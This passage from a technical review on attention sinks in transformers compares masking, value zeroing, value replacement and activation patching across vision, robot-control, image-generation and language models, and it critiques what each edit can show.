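The theorem shows that the output approaches the correct average as $g$ grows, so these weights are sufficient for the task. It does not show whether a trained model would have to find them.

The sink in this construction has the largest value in the sequence, whereas the first token of LLaMA3-8B has an unusually small one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier accounts are right about the first token and that tagging describes the later sinks, which would reduce the apparent conflict between the two results.

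They also tried to link tagging to performance by compressing Phi-3 Medium to half its size with three methods. One of them, OATS, explicitly preserves the low-rank part of each weight matrix, from which the sinks seem to arise. The models compressed with the other two methods, which do not preserve this part, lost some of their sinks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all three compressed models scored similarly without worked examples in the prompt, but the OATS model's lead grew as the number of examples rose to five. This is consistent with tags helping the model separate the examples, but the methods change many weights besides those that create sinks, so the lead may have another cause.

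### Two signatures

Fesser and colleagues argue that null sinks and broadcast sinks both exist and can occur in the same model. A null sink has a value close to zero, so a head can write almost nothing by attending to it. A broadcast sink has a value of ordinary size, so the tokens that attend to it receive a shared update. In their first result, they state how small a null sink's value has to be.

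Call token s an $\epsilon$-sink if every query in some group gives it a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$. Suppose the head's output for each of those queries has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The proof splits the output into the sink's part and the rest. The rest has total weight at most $\epsilon$, so its length is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. The length of the sink's part is at most the sum of the lengths of the output and the rest, and dividing by the sink's weight gives the bound.

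The bound is tighter when the sink holds more of the attention. Suppose $V_{\max} = 4$ and the output has a norm of at most 0.05. If the sink holds 99% of the attention, its value can have a norm of at most 0.09. If it holds 80%, the norm can be as large as 1.06, because the other tokens may cancel the sink's contribution. A quiet head with a moderate sink is therefore poor evidence for a null sink, unless the researcher also measures the value.

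A broadcast sink can be seen in the attention output table, which has one row for each token's update. If every query attends almost entirely to s, every row is close to a multiple of $v_s$, and the table has a rank of about one. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values give the strength of each independent direction in the table. Singular values of 10 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.01, and two equal singular values give 2.

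A low rank here describes the head's output and does not imply that the tokens become alike. A perfect sink adds the same vector to every token, which leaves the differences between them unchanged.

Large activations are a less specific sign of a null sink. Fesser and colleagues show that either a strong direction in the query and key matrices or a very large residual stream at the sink can raise the attention score enough for a query to select the sink. Neither determines the sink's value vector, so the first token's very large coordinates are not enough to identify it as a null sink.

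### Toy tasks with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance what a sink is for in a pretrained model, so Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks, each designed to make a particular kind of sink useful.

The null task trains one attention head on sequences of 32 random vectors. The head must write nothing for tokens marked by a fixed direction in the input and reproduce all other tokens, so it would fail if it always wrote or never wrote. Training produced a sink whose value approached zero, and did so fastest when the head had to write nothing for about half the tokens.

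The interventions used a close variant with a reserved token that is the same in every sequence. Tokens that needed no update placed 99.29% of their attention on this token, and the others placed 1.22%. After the output projection, the reserved token's value had a norm of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. The table below shows the effects of the interventions. Task error is the mean squared error, and the last two columns give the root-mean-square change in an output coordinate.

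| Edit at the sink | Task error | Change where no update is needed | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0187 | 0 | 0 |
| Its value set to zero | 0.0187 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| The sink value from another sequence | 0.0187 | 0 | 0 |
| An ordinary value from another sequence | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Attention redirected by score masking | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

Zeroing the value has no effect because the value is already close to zero. Inserting an ordinary value in the same place does cause damage, which shows that the attention weights can transmit a vector and that the head's output is small because the value is small. Since $B$ is close to zero, nearly all the damage from masking comes from the renormalisation term $C$. Masking does less damage than inserting one ordinary value, probably because it inserts an average of many values, which partly cancel.

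The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. The reserved token is the same in every sequence, so this edit presumably replaced its value vector with an identical one.

In the broadcast task, a model with two attention layers must find the token that lies furthest along a fixed direction, rotate it and add the result to every position. This source token varies between sequences. In one trained model, the first layer did the broadcasting. The source token's value had a norm of about 5.5, as did other tokens' values, and the update had a stable rank of about one.

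Fesser and colleagues ran the interventions on a model in which both layers attended strongly to the source, with average weights of 92.90% and 96.68%. They edited one layer at a time. Besides the usual error, they measured how far the output was from the answer that would be correct if the source came from a second, "donor" sequence. A small distance means that the edit transferred the donor's content.

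| Edit | Error, layer 1 | Error, layer 2 | Distance to donor's answer, layer 1 | Distance to donor's answer, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Source's value set to zero | 4.37 | 3.07 | 6.88 | 3.15 |
| Donor's source value | 0.10 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 0.23 |
| Donor's ordinary value | 0.26 | 2.01 | 1.89 | 2.12 |
| Another token's value set to zero | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.92 | 1.91 |
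| Attention redirected by score masking | 0.59 | 2.27 | 2.54 | 2.33 |

Replacing the values in layer 2 with donor values moves the output most of the way to the donor's answer, so the value there carries the content. The same replacement in layer 1 barely affects the output. A researcher who only zeroed values would wrongly conclude that both layers broadcast the source and that layer 1 matters more.

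Layer 1 evidently needs some value at the source position, but it hardly matters which source the value comes from. Even substituting an ordinary token's value does far less damage than substituting zero. Much of the damage from zeroing may therefore come from losing something that most values share, or from giving the later layers an input they never received in training.

### Two clusters in a pretrained model

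DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. Fesser and colleagues found that in its two largest versions, and in the image model OpenCLIP-L-16, the main sink in the early layers is the class token, an extra token that summarises the image. In later layers, the main sinks are image patches. The sinks are concentrated in particular heads. Some heads of DINOv2-L have a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never have one.

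For every sink in DINOv2-G, the largest version, they plotted the norm of its value relative to ordinary values against the stable rank of the head's update. The sinks formed two clusters. In early to middle layers, the sink values had less than 0.2 times the ordinary norm, as expected of null sinks. In deeper layers, they had ordinary norms and the updates had a stable rank of about one, as expected of broadcast sinks. Another version of the model has registers, which are spare tokens that training can use for any purpose. These registers absorbed most of the sink attention and divided into the same two kinds, most of them null.

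The number of sinks depends on how strictly a sink is defined. Fesser and colleagues trained an ordinary vision transformer and counted a token as a sink if at least 90% of queries gave it at least half their attention. They found 0.25 null and 0.09 broadcast sinks per image. When they required this of every query, both figures fell to 0.02.

The clusters show only a correlation between norms, ranks and depth. To test the clusters, Fesser and colleagues edited the sinks and measured how much the model's final patch representations changed. The algebra and the toy tasks suggest what to expect from these edits.

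| Edit at the sink | Null sink | Broadcast sink, same value for every image | Broadcast sink, value specific to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value set to zero | Small change | Large change | Large change |
| Sink value from another image | Small change | Small change | Large change |
| Ordinary value | Large change | Large change | Large change |
| Attention removed | Large change | Large change | Large change |

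The sinks with small values behaved as null sinks should. Setting their value to zero, replacing it with the head's average sink value, or using another image's sink value made little difference. Inserting an ordinary value or removing the attention was much more disruptive.

For the sinks with values of ordinary size, zeroing the value or removing the attention changed the final representations substantially. Replacing the value with the head's average sink value or another image's sink value had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. The results therefore match the middle column, and the broadcast value hardly differs between images.

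The tested heads mostly send out a constant vector, which resembles a learned bias that the head applies more or less strongly. This affects how to interpret broadcast sinks, which other researchers have described as places where a vision model collects information about the whole image and sends it back to the patches. The heads also differ from the toy model, where the task required the value to carry new content each time. Neither the value norm nor the rank could distinguish these cases, because a constant vector and an image-specific one of the same length produce the same signature.

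The test measures changes in the representations, not whether the model became worse at any task. It also covers only selected heads, so others may broadcast content that does depend on the image.

### Where a norm stops being evidence

Value norms are most conclusive when they rule out the null account. If a sink holds 99% of a query's attention and has a value of length 2, and no other value is longer than 4, the head's output must be at least 1.94 long. The head is therefore writing something, and the null account is wrong for that query. The norms don't show whether the rest of the model uses this output, since other heads may cancel it and later layers may not respond to it.

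A small value vector is weak evidence that a token contributes little to the attention output. Suppose a sink receives 90% of the attention and its value is a tenth as long as an ordinary one, while 50 other tokens with ordinary values share the remaining 10% equally. The sink contributes 0.09 of an ordinary value's length, which is the largest single term in the sum, and each of the other tokens contributes 0.002. Those 50 contributions add up to 0.1 only if they all point in exactly the same direction.

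The result also depends on where the values are measured. Gu and colleagues compare value vectors inside the head, whereas the toy null task and the contribution weights use values after the output projection. The projection stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a value vector that is short relative to those of other tokens before the projection can be relatively long after it.

Finally, later layers respond to particular directions. In the worked example, token s contributes 0.08 to the first coordinate and u contributes 0.20 to the second. If an MLP neuron multiplies the first coordinate by 30 and ignores the second, s shifts its input by 2.4 and u has no effect. Measurements at the head cannot detect this because the multiplication happens later. Zheng and colleagues found such a case in their robot-control model, which depends on the first token even though that token's value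 is small.

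## Masking, zeroing and replacing values in large trained models

The standard tools come from two 2023 papers. Geva and colleagues used score masking, which they called attention knockout, to trace how language models recall facts. Mohebbi and colleagues used value zeroing to measure how much each token contributes to the others.

Most later studies apply only one of these edits. A few recent ones apply both to the same token in the same model, and some also replace values.

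### The first token of a robot-control model

Zheng and colleagues made the fullest comparison. Their model, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its input starts with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, followed by image tokens and language tokens. The action expert, an 18-layer part of the model, then generates 50 actions together by refining random noise in ten steps. The robot carries out the first five actions before the model generates a new set.

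Although the BOS token looks like a null sink, its norm-weighted attention in the action expert's second layer is 0.57, compared with at most 0.69 for all the language tokens together if their values had the median length. The BOS token receives 78.0% of the attention in that layer, and its value has a length of 0.73. The language tokens together receive 11.2%, and their values have a median length of 6.19.

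Zheng and colleagues first edited the BOS token on 15 initial states and measured the root-mean-square difference between the final actions with and without the edit. Each pair of runs shared the same observation and starting noise. They then ran whole episodes in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with 50 attempts at each of five tasks, such as closing a fridge or opening a drawer.

| Edit to the BOS token | Median change in the final actions | Successes out of 250 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
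|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 | |
| Value zeroing | 0.238 | 140 | +13.2 (+7.0 to +19.4) |
| Score masking | 0.036 | 116 | +3.6 (−1.5 to +8.7) |
| Value replacement | 0.003 | 107 | 0.0 (−4.6 to +4.6) |

Two unedited runs on the same observation differ by about 0.33 when they start from different noise. Zeroing the BOS value therefore changes the actions roughly 70% as much as changing the starting noise does, and replacing the value changes them about 1% as much.

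### Presence and variation

Zeroing and replacement give such different results because they remove different parts of the value. Suppose the BOS value on input $x$ is a constant $c$, the same for every input, plus a part $d(x)$ that varies. With the attention weight $a$ held fixed, the two edits change a head's output by

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = -a\,(c + d(x)), \qquad \Delta_{\text{replace}} = a\,(d(x') - d(x)),$$

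where $x'$ is the donor, the input that supplies the new value. The constant cancels in the second formula. Zeroing therefore tests whether the model depends on the value being there at all, and replacement tests whether it depends on what is specific to this input.

The BOS token matters in the first way and hardly at all in the second. Zheng and colleagues also replaced only the value's direction or only its length, and the median change never exceeded 0.003. They conclude that the value acts as an approximately shared bias, a nearly fixed vector that the model adds regardless of what the robot sees.

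Replacing the BOS value can have no effect for two reasons. The model may ignore variation in the value, or the value may vary so little that the donor supplies almost the same vector. In both cases the value is close to a constant in practice, but only the first would show that the model tolerates a different BOS value.

### Why does masking change the actions less?

Masking differs from zeroing only in that it frees the BOS token's share of the attention for other tokens. Freeing that share brought the final actions most of the way back to normal on all 15 initial states.

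Zheng and colleagues found that masking changed the attention layers' immediate output more than zeroing did (5.67 on average, compared with 2.96), even though it changed the final actions less. They were testing whether masking might have a smaller effect on the actions because the other tokens, once they receive more attention, supply nearly the same vector as the one that disappeared, so that the renormalisation term $C$ replaces the value contribution $B$. The measurements contradict that explanation.

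They leave the reason open. Their local measurement holds each layer's inputs fixed, but the final actions depend on 18 layers and ten rounds of refinement, through which some disturbances may shrink and others grow. An average length also doesn't capture direction. One untested possibility is that after masking, each head still outputs a weighted average of real values, much as it did in training, while zeroing removes a constant that the later layers depend on.

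### An ablation that helps

The edit that changes the actions most also raises the success rate most, which indicates that this model does better on these tasks without the BOS value. Measuring only the change in the actions would make the BOS value look important to the robot's work.

The gain varied by task, with successes at closing the fridge rising from 19 to 33 out of 50 and successes at picking up and placing an object staying at 32. In a second run, Zheng and colleagues tested halving the BOS value as well as zeroing it. Zeroing raised successes from 114 to 129, or 6.0 percentage points (95% interval +0.2 to +11.8), and halving raised them to 128. On five reversed tasks, such as closing a cabinet instead of opening it, zeroing raised successes from 99 to 118.

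When the robot succeeded both with and without the BOS value on the original tasks, it took an average of 393 simulation steps without it and 443 with it. Every episode has a time limit, so faster movement could turn some failures into successes without making the robot more skilful. On this checkpoint (one saved version of the trained model), the size of the BOS value correlates with the size of the robot's actions. This relation did not appear on a second checkpoint, and Zheng and colleagues do not treat the gain as a general property of BOS tokens.

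The runs are also not exactly repeatable. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which can slightly change an action and so change how the robot touches an object. In three runs of the same 250 episodes, the unedited model succeeded 107, 113 and 114 times, and the first and last runs had different outcomes in 27 episodes. Zheng and colleagues therefore compare an edited model only with the unedited model in the same run.

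With replacement, the total stayed at 107, but 17 successes became failures and 17 failures became successes. Most of these 34 reversals could also be ordinary variation between runs, so they are not evidence of a large effect, although the equal totals do not show that the robot behaved identically.

### The first and last action tokens

Earlier work on such models called the first and last of the 50 action tokens "radial action sinks" because they attract extra attention. The excess is modest. Together the two tokens receive 5.4% of the attention that goes to action tokens, compared with 4.0% if all 50 received equal shares. Zheng and colleagues traced the excess to the model's position encoding. When they removed this encoding from the action tokens in the relevant layers, the excess disappeared in all but the last stage of refinement.

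The endpoints' value vectors are about as long as those of other action tokens, unlike the small values of a null sink. Each endpoint adds roughly one and a half times as much to the attention output as the average action token. Zheng and colleagues edited both endpoints in every layer. As a control, they replaced the values of two interior tokens with values from the start of another episode of the same task.

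| Edit | Action tokens edited | Successes out of 250 | Change in the five executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 113 | 0 |
| Score masking | First and last | 121 | 0.011 |
| Value zeroing | First and last | 120 | 0.021 |
| Value replacement, donor 1 | First and last | 104 | 0.003 |
| Value replacement, donor 2 | First and last | 95 | 0.016 |
| Value replacement, donor 3 | First and last | 105 | 0.017 |
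| Value replacement, donor 1 | Third and fourth | 42 | 0.006 |
| Value replacement, donor 1 | Third and fifth | 50 | 0.006 |

Masking and zeroing the endpoints give similar results, +3.2 and +2.8 points, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Replacing the endpoints' values loses 3.2 to 7.2 points, while replacing those of the third and fourth tokens loses 28.4.

A large loss after replacement does not prove that the original value carried useful information, because the donor's value may mislead the model. For the interior tokens, the edit inserts a direction from the start of an episode into a plan for a later moment, and a wrong direction could do more harm than no direction. Zheng and colleagues did not mask or zero the interior tokens, so their experiment does not show how much worse the robot would perform without those values.

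Another weakness of the control is that the robot executes the third, fourth and fifth actions before planning again, but only the first of the two endpoints. Interior tokens may therefore matter more because of their position or because the robot carries out their actions. Replacing the values of two tokens in the middle of the plan whose actions the robot never executes would separate these explanations, but Zheng and colleagues did not run that test.

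The effect of replacing the endpoints also differed widely between tasks, which the total doesn't show. With the first donor, replacement lowered success at opening a cabinet by 18 points and raised success at opening a drawer by 14. Zheng and colleagues therefore don't claim that the endpoints are dispensable.

They also tested SmolVLA, a smaller robot model with no BOS token. Of the tokens before the action tokens, the one that receives the most attention encodes the robot's physical state. Masking this token or removing its value changed the actions strongly, and replacing its value with one from another example changed them about as much as new starting noise did. The token thus carries information specific to the moment, unlike the BOS token in π0.5. The test used only eight artificial cases and no complete episodes.

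### Sinks in Stable Diffusion 3

Wu and Summa tested whether the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 needs its most attended tokens, called attention sinks. The model starts from noise and refines an image over a series of steps, and its attention layers handle text and image tokens together. The strongest sink is not always the same token, so for each head and each step, they masked the key that received the most attention on average. They generated images for 553 prompts with and without the masking, using the same random seed for both.

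They measured CLIP-T, HPS-v2 and LPIPS. CLIP-T is the similarity between prompt and image, computed with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. HPS-v2 is a score from a model trained to predict which images people prefer. LPIPS is a distance that approximates how different two images look, and it is zero for identical images.

| Keys masked in each head | Change in CLIP-T (95% interval) | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS distance from the original image |
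|---|---|---|---|
| Top key, layer 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to +0.0007) | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| Top key, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to +0.0020) | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Top five keys, layer 12 | +0.0011 (+0.0003 to +0.0020) | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

Wu and Summa treat a change of less than 0.002 in CLIP-T as practically no change, and all three averages fall within that margin. A test in which another model answers questions about the images also showed no effect specific to sinks. But the pictures changed visibly in layout, viewpoint and style. Wu and Summa interpret this to mean that the most attended tokens can influence how the picture looks without being necessary for the meaning of the prompt.

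A comparison with masking random keys tested whether the visual change was specific to sinks. It used a stronger edit, masking the same keys in every head of layer 12, on 64 prompts. Masking the top key gave an LPIPS distance of 0.347, about 6.5 times the 0.053 for a random key. With five keys, the distance was 0.436, about four times the 0.104 for random keys.

This comparison matches the number of keys but not the amount of attention they hold. The sequence has more than 4,000 tokens, so a typical random key holds very little attention, and masking it releases almost none. Sinks also differ in type from most other tokens, since 47,999 of the 48,000 sinks that Wu and Summa classified were text tokens. Masking only text sinks gave a distance of 0.160, while masking only image sinks gave 0.037. A fairer control would mask ordinary text tokens with a similar total share of attention. Without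 it, the sixfold difference may reflect the amount of attention masked and the type of token as much as anything particular to sinks.

The evidence about the sink's value is more limited. In a separate series on 32 prompts, Wu and Summa moved the value halfway to the mean, replaced it with the mean, or set it to zero. Their plot shows a flat curve with every 95% interval including zero, and they conclude that the value isn't needed for alignment either.

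A sample of 32 prompts is too small to support a margin of 0.002. In the matching series for scores, the interval at full masking runs from −0.0034 to +0.0025, so it includes changes larger than the margin in both directions. It is also unclear which tokens Wu and Summa edited in the value series. To check the strongest dose in the score series, they measured attention to the first token in the sequence, which was the top sink in fewer than 0.2% of cases. If they also edited that token in the value series, that series provides little evidence about the real sinks.

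The paper reports LPIPS distances for the masking experiments but not for the value series. The large change in the pictures could therefore come from the lost value or from the extra weight on other tokens.

Stronger edits also change the conclusion. When Wu and Summa masked 10 keys in every head, HPS-v2 fell by 0.005 more than after random masking, and when they masked 50, it fell by 0.020 more. CLIP-T showed no clear change even at 50 keys, although its interval there (−0.008 to +0.004) was again wider than the margin.

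### Three edits in three image generators

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, applied both edits to selected sinks and reported them on the same scale. They studied two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, and one autoregressive model, Infinity-2B, which builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. In each model they chose the 50 heads with the most concentrated attention and tried three edits:

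- a logit penalty, which subtracts 10 from the sinks' scores
- value substitution, which in this study means setting the sinks' values to zero
- head pruning, which removes the heads' whole output

The penalty is close to full masking in most cases. Subtracting 10 from a score multiplies its exponential by about 0.00005, which lowers an attention weight of 0.80 to about 0.0002. Only an extremely strong sink would keep a substantial weight. For example, a weight of 0.9999 would fall to about 0.31.

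The table gives the average percentage change over two tests of how well images match their prompts and two models of human preference.

| Edit to the 50 sink heads | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit penalty | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Value zeroing | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Head pruning | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

Zeroing does more damage than the penalty in all three models, as it does for the final actions in π0.5. The gap in Z-Image is only 0.22 percentage points, so the evidence for this ranking comes mainly from the other two models, especially Infinity-2B.

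Li and colleagues consider the zeroing result consistent with sink values carrying useful information, but it is equally consistent with the values acting as a constant that the model has adapted to in training. They did not insert values from another image. In π0.5, that edit showed that the value hardly depends on the input.

Head pruning is even weaker evidence about sinks because it removes everything a head does. On Z-Image, pruning sink heads lowered the average by 2.36%, compared with 1.84% for 50 random heads and 1.60% for the 50 heads with the least concentrated attention. Most of the loss from pruning sink heads would therefore probably occur with any 50 heads.

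Removing a whole token produced the most striking result. The first token of Infinity-2B represents the whole image at the coarsest scale, and it is the strongest sink in 37.52% of the heads that Li and colleagues examined. Removing it from the first stage onwards lowered the score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for, from 64.56 to 11.37. Removing it only from the fourth stage onwards lowered the score to 62.90. In FLUX.1, removing three frequent sink positions throughout generation lowered the score only from 67.14 to 64.81.

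The first token of Infinity-2B is a sink, but early in generation it is also the model's only summary of the whole picture. Removing it takes away content as well as a sink, so the results don't show that autoregressive models need their sinks and diffusion models don't. The token matters early on and hardly at all later, which fits a loss of content well, since the later stages have finer versions of the image to draw on. Li and colleagues interpret their score changes as showing that a pathway matters, not as isolated effects of sinks.

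The averages also need careful interpretation because one of the four scores, ImageReward, can fall below zero, so its percentage loss can exceed 100%. When Li and colleagues removed the first token of Infinity-2B from the start, ImageReward fell from 0.9761 to −0.8055, a drop of about 183%. The reported average loss of 91.02% is therefore larger than the loss on either test of prompt matching.

### Language models have only half the comparison

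As of October 2026, no language-model study appears to have both masked a token and zeroed its value. The available evidence comes from separate studies of different models.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* that zeroing the first token's value causes a negligible loss of performance. They describe the sink as an implicit gate that scales the other tokens' contribution by $1-a$. Masking the first token would open every gate fully, so their account predicts that masking should do harm where zeroing does not. The zeroing experiment alone cannot confirm this.

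In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero in two language models that also process video and audio. This removed most of the attention to the sink. On DailyOmni, a set of questions about videos, accuracy fell from 54.14% to 48.62% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.71% to 37.76% in SALMONN2+.

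Yoo and colleagues conclude that the sink's key carries functional information. But their edit both releases the sink's share of attention and removes most of the sink's value contribution, and either effect could explain the loss. Yoo and colleagues would have to zero the sink's value in the same two models to separate these effects.

Where the released attention goes also matters. In one example from a vision-language model in *VisiPruner* (2025), removing the image tokens that acted as sinks released 0.0534 of the attention. The text sinks in the system prompt gained 0.0505, about 95% of that amount.

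If the remaining sinks also have small values, masking one of several sinks barely changes the head's output, so it can look harmless. A language-model study that runs both edits would need to report how many sinks remain.

### Where the two edits agree and where they part

The table lists the results from π0.5 and the image generators alongside those Fesser and colleagues found for null and broadcast sinks in the vision transformer DINOv2.

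| Tokens | Outcome measured | Masking | Value zeroing | Another input's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null sinks, DINOv2 | Change in final representations | Large | Small | Small |
| Broadcast sinks, DINOv2 | Change in final representations | Large | Large | Small |
| BOS token, π0.5 | Change in final actions | 0.036 | 0.238 | 0.003 |
| BOS token, π0.5 | Success rate | +3.6 points | +13.2 points | 0.0 points |
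| Endpoints, π0.5 | Success rate | +3.2 points | +2.8 points | −3.2 to −7.2 points |
| Top sinks, Stable Diffusion 3 | Match with the prompt | No clear change | No clear change, on 32 prompts | Not tested |
| Sinks in 50 heads, Infinity-2B | Average of four scores | −2.79% | −5.45% | Not tested |

The null sinks in DINOv2 and the BOS token in π0.5 both receive strong attention and have small values, but they respond differently to masking and zeroing. In DINOv2, masking does more damage because it shifts attention to other tokens, while losing the value hardly matters. In π0.5, zeroing the value changes the actions far more than masking does. A small value therefore does not predict which edit will have the larger effect.

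Agreement between the edits can also have more than one explanation. Both edits cause large changes for the broadcast sinks because both remove a vector that the model uses. Neither has a clear effect for the endpoints in π0.5 or the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3. This may mean that the tokens are unnecessary or that the measure cannot detect what they do. The LPIPS distances support the second explanation for Stable Diffusion 3, at least for masking.

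The choice of outcome measure affects the conclusion. Distances between outputs, such as LPIPS or the change in a robot's actions, show how much an edit changed the output but not whether it did harm. A smaller distance can also accompany greater harm. In π0.5, replacing the third and fourth action tokens moved the executed actions by only 0.006 and lowered success by 28.4 points, while replacing the endpoints with the second donor's values moved them by 0.016 and lowered success by 7.2 points.

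Task-success scores measure whether an edit helps or harms, but they can miss large changes in behaviour. CLIP-T barely changes when the whole layout of a picture does, because the new picture may match the prompt just as well. That score may be enough for someone who wants to speed up an image generator, but it leaves out most of the evidence about what the sink does. The claim that a model "does not need" a token is therefore incomplete without both the edit and the outcome.

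## Patching attention patterns, keys and values separately

Masking and zeroing remove something from a head, so a researcher mostly learns how much the model's behaviour changes. Activation patching instead copies an activation from one run of the model into another. If the two runs have different correct answers, the patched run may switch to a new answer, which can reveal what the copied activation carried.

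### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head uses one set of weights for where it looks and another for what it copies, so patching can separate the two. Elhage and colleagues call these parts the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j.$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, and $W_{OV}$ combines the value matrix and the output projection. The attended token's vector $x_j$ appears in both formulas, so any edit to $x_j$ changes both the token's key and its value. To change only one, a researcher has to edit the key or value directly, or give the QK and OV circuits different versions of $x_j$.

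The QK and OV circuits of an induction head use different information from the same token. Induction heads, studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), continue repeated text by making B more likely after "A B … A". They depend on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's residual stream. At the second A, the induction head's QK circuit uses this information, not B's identity, to attend to B as a token that came after an A. The OV circuit then copies B.

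Olsson and colleagues tested this account by training models in which each token's key is a learned mix of its own key and the previous token's key, while the values are unchanged. A key then contains information about the previous token even if no earlier head has copied it there. With this change, one-layer models show a sharp improvement in using earlier text during training, which otherwise appears only in deeper models.

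Another way to test a QK circuit is to replace the head's attention pattern with a handwritten one. In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating each head this avoided. For the previous-token head, always attending to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. Since he changed only the scores, the missing quarter must come from attention that these rules don't describe.

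### Patching one input of a head

Path patching changes what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described the method in 2023. Suppose an earlier head adds the vector $w$ to the residual stream in the run being edited and $w'$ in another run. A researcher can patch only the query input of a later head as follows.

1. Run the model on both inputs and store $w$ and $w'$.
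2. In the run to be edited, calculate the later head's query from $x - w + w'$, but its keys and values from the original $x$.
3. Recalculate the head's attention pattern and let the model continue.

The key and value inputs can be patched separately in the same way. Patching a head's query or key input changes its attention pattern but not its values, and patching its value input changes only the values. In the induction example, replacing the previous-token head's contribution to the keys should stop the induction head from attending to B. Replacing its contribution to the values should have little effect, because the induction head copies B and not the information about which token came before it.

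The effects of patching the query, key and value inputs separately need not add up to the effect of patching all three together. The query multiplies the key in the attention score, and the resulting weight multiplies the value, so the effect of patching one input can depend on whether another is also patched.

In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy the name "John" to the output when a sentence introduces John and Mary and then has Mary give something to somebody. If a researcher ablates these heads, backup heads in later layers begin to copy the name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses a query-only edit to investigate which part of the earlier heads' output controls this response.

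One experiment took the change that ablation makes in the earlier heads' output and applied it only to the queries of later heads. It also separated the part of the change along the direction that directly raises the model's score for "John" as the next word from the rest. Leaving out the "John" part made little difference to most backup heads. Because the keys and values stayed the same, the rest of the change must have affected these heads through their attention. How strongly the model already predicts "John" therefore explains at most part of their response.

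### Ablating a head while freezing the patterns

Path patching can become laborious when an ablated head affects many later heads. Olsson and colleagues instead hold all attention patterns fixed, a method they call pattern-preserving ablation. It requires two runs on the same text:

1. Run the unedited model, save every attention pattern and discard the output.
2. Run the model again with the chosen head's result set to zero, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

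In a full ablation, later heads calculate new attention patterns from the edited residual stream. With saved patterns, removing the head can still change later values, but changes in later queries and keys have no effect. The method therefore measures the head's effect through later values and its direct effect on the output and the MLPs, but not its effect through later attention patterns.

The induction example shows how much it can hide.

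| Head ablated | Full ablation | Pattern-preserving ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The induction head can't find B, and the prediction fails | The induction head still attends to B and copies it |
| Induction head | No head copies B, and the prediction fails | No head copies B, and the prediction fails |

The mechanism should produce these results when no other head does the same work. The previous-token head mainly affects the induction head's keys, so it is essential under full ablation but looks nearly useless under pattern-preserving ablation.

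Freezing the patterns also makes each head's output a linear function of the residual stream, because $A_{ij}$ is then a constant. In a two-layer model with no MLPs and one head per layer ($h_1$, then $h_2$), the output is, apart from a final rescaling, the sum of four terms: the original token, what $h_1$ writes directly, what $h_2$ reads from the original tokens, and what $h_2$ reads from $h_1$. A pattern-preserving ablation of $h_1$ subtracts the two terms that contain $h_1$. In a model with MLPs, the output does not divide this neatly, because MLPs are nonlinear.

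Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation in their main results on small models. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

Freezing the patterns could not have distorted the measured effect of these induction heads. They form in the last layer of those models, so there are no later patterns to freeze, and full ablation would give the same result. The method could still greatly understate the importance of the previous-token heads that the induction heads depend on. The finding shows that the induction heads are necessary for the effect, but not how much each half of the circuit contributes.

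In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) investigated whether particular attention heads make a language model's predictions fit human reading times less well. They ablated each head, measured the change in fit, and tested whether it correlated with how strongly the head showed induction or followed the sentence's grammar. They report that full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results in their models, but give no figures for the comparison.

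This agreement is limited evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter. Some of the models had one attention layer, where the two methods must give identical results, and others had two, where the methods must agree for every head in the second layer. The Pythia models had 6 to 24 layers, so agreement there would be stronger evidence. But no correlation in the main analysis remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and two methods can easily agree when neither finds a clear effect.

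### A pattern patch and an output patch with different answers

In a better experiment, copying the attention pattern and copying the head's whole output should lead to different answers. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) built such a test in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, using looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times.

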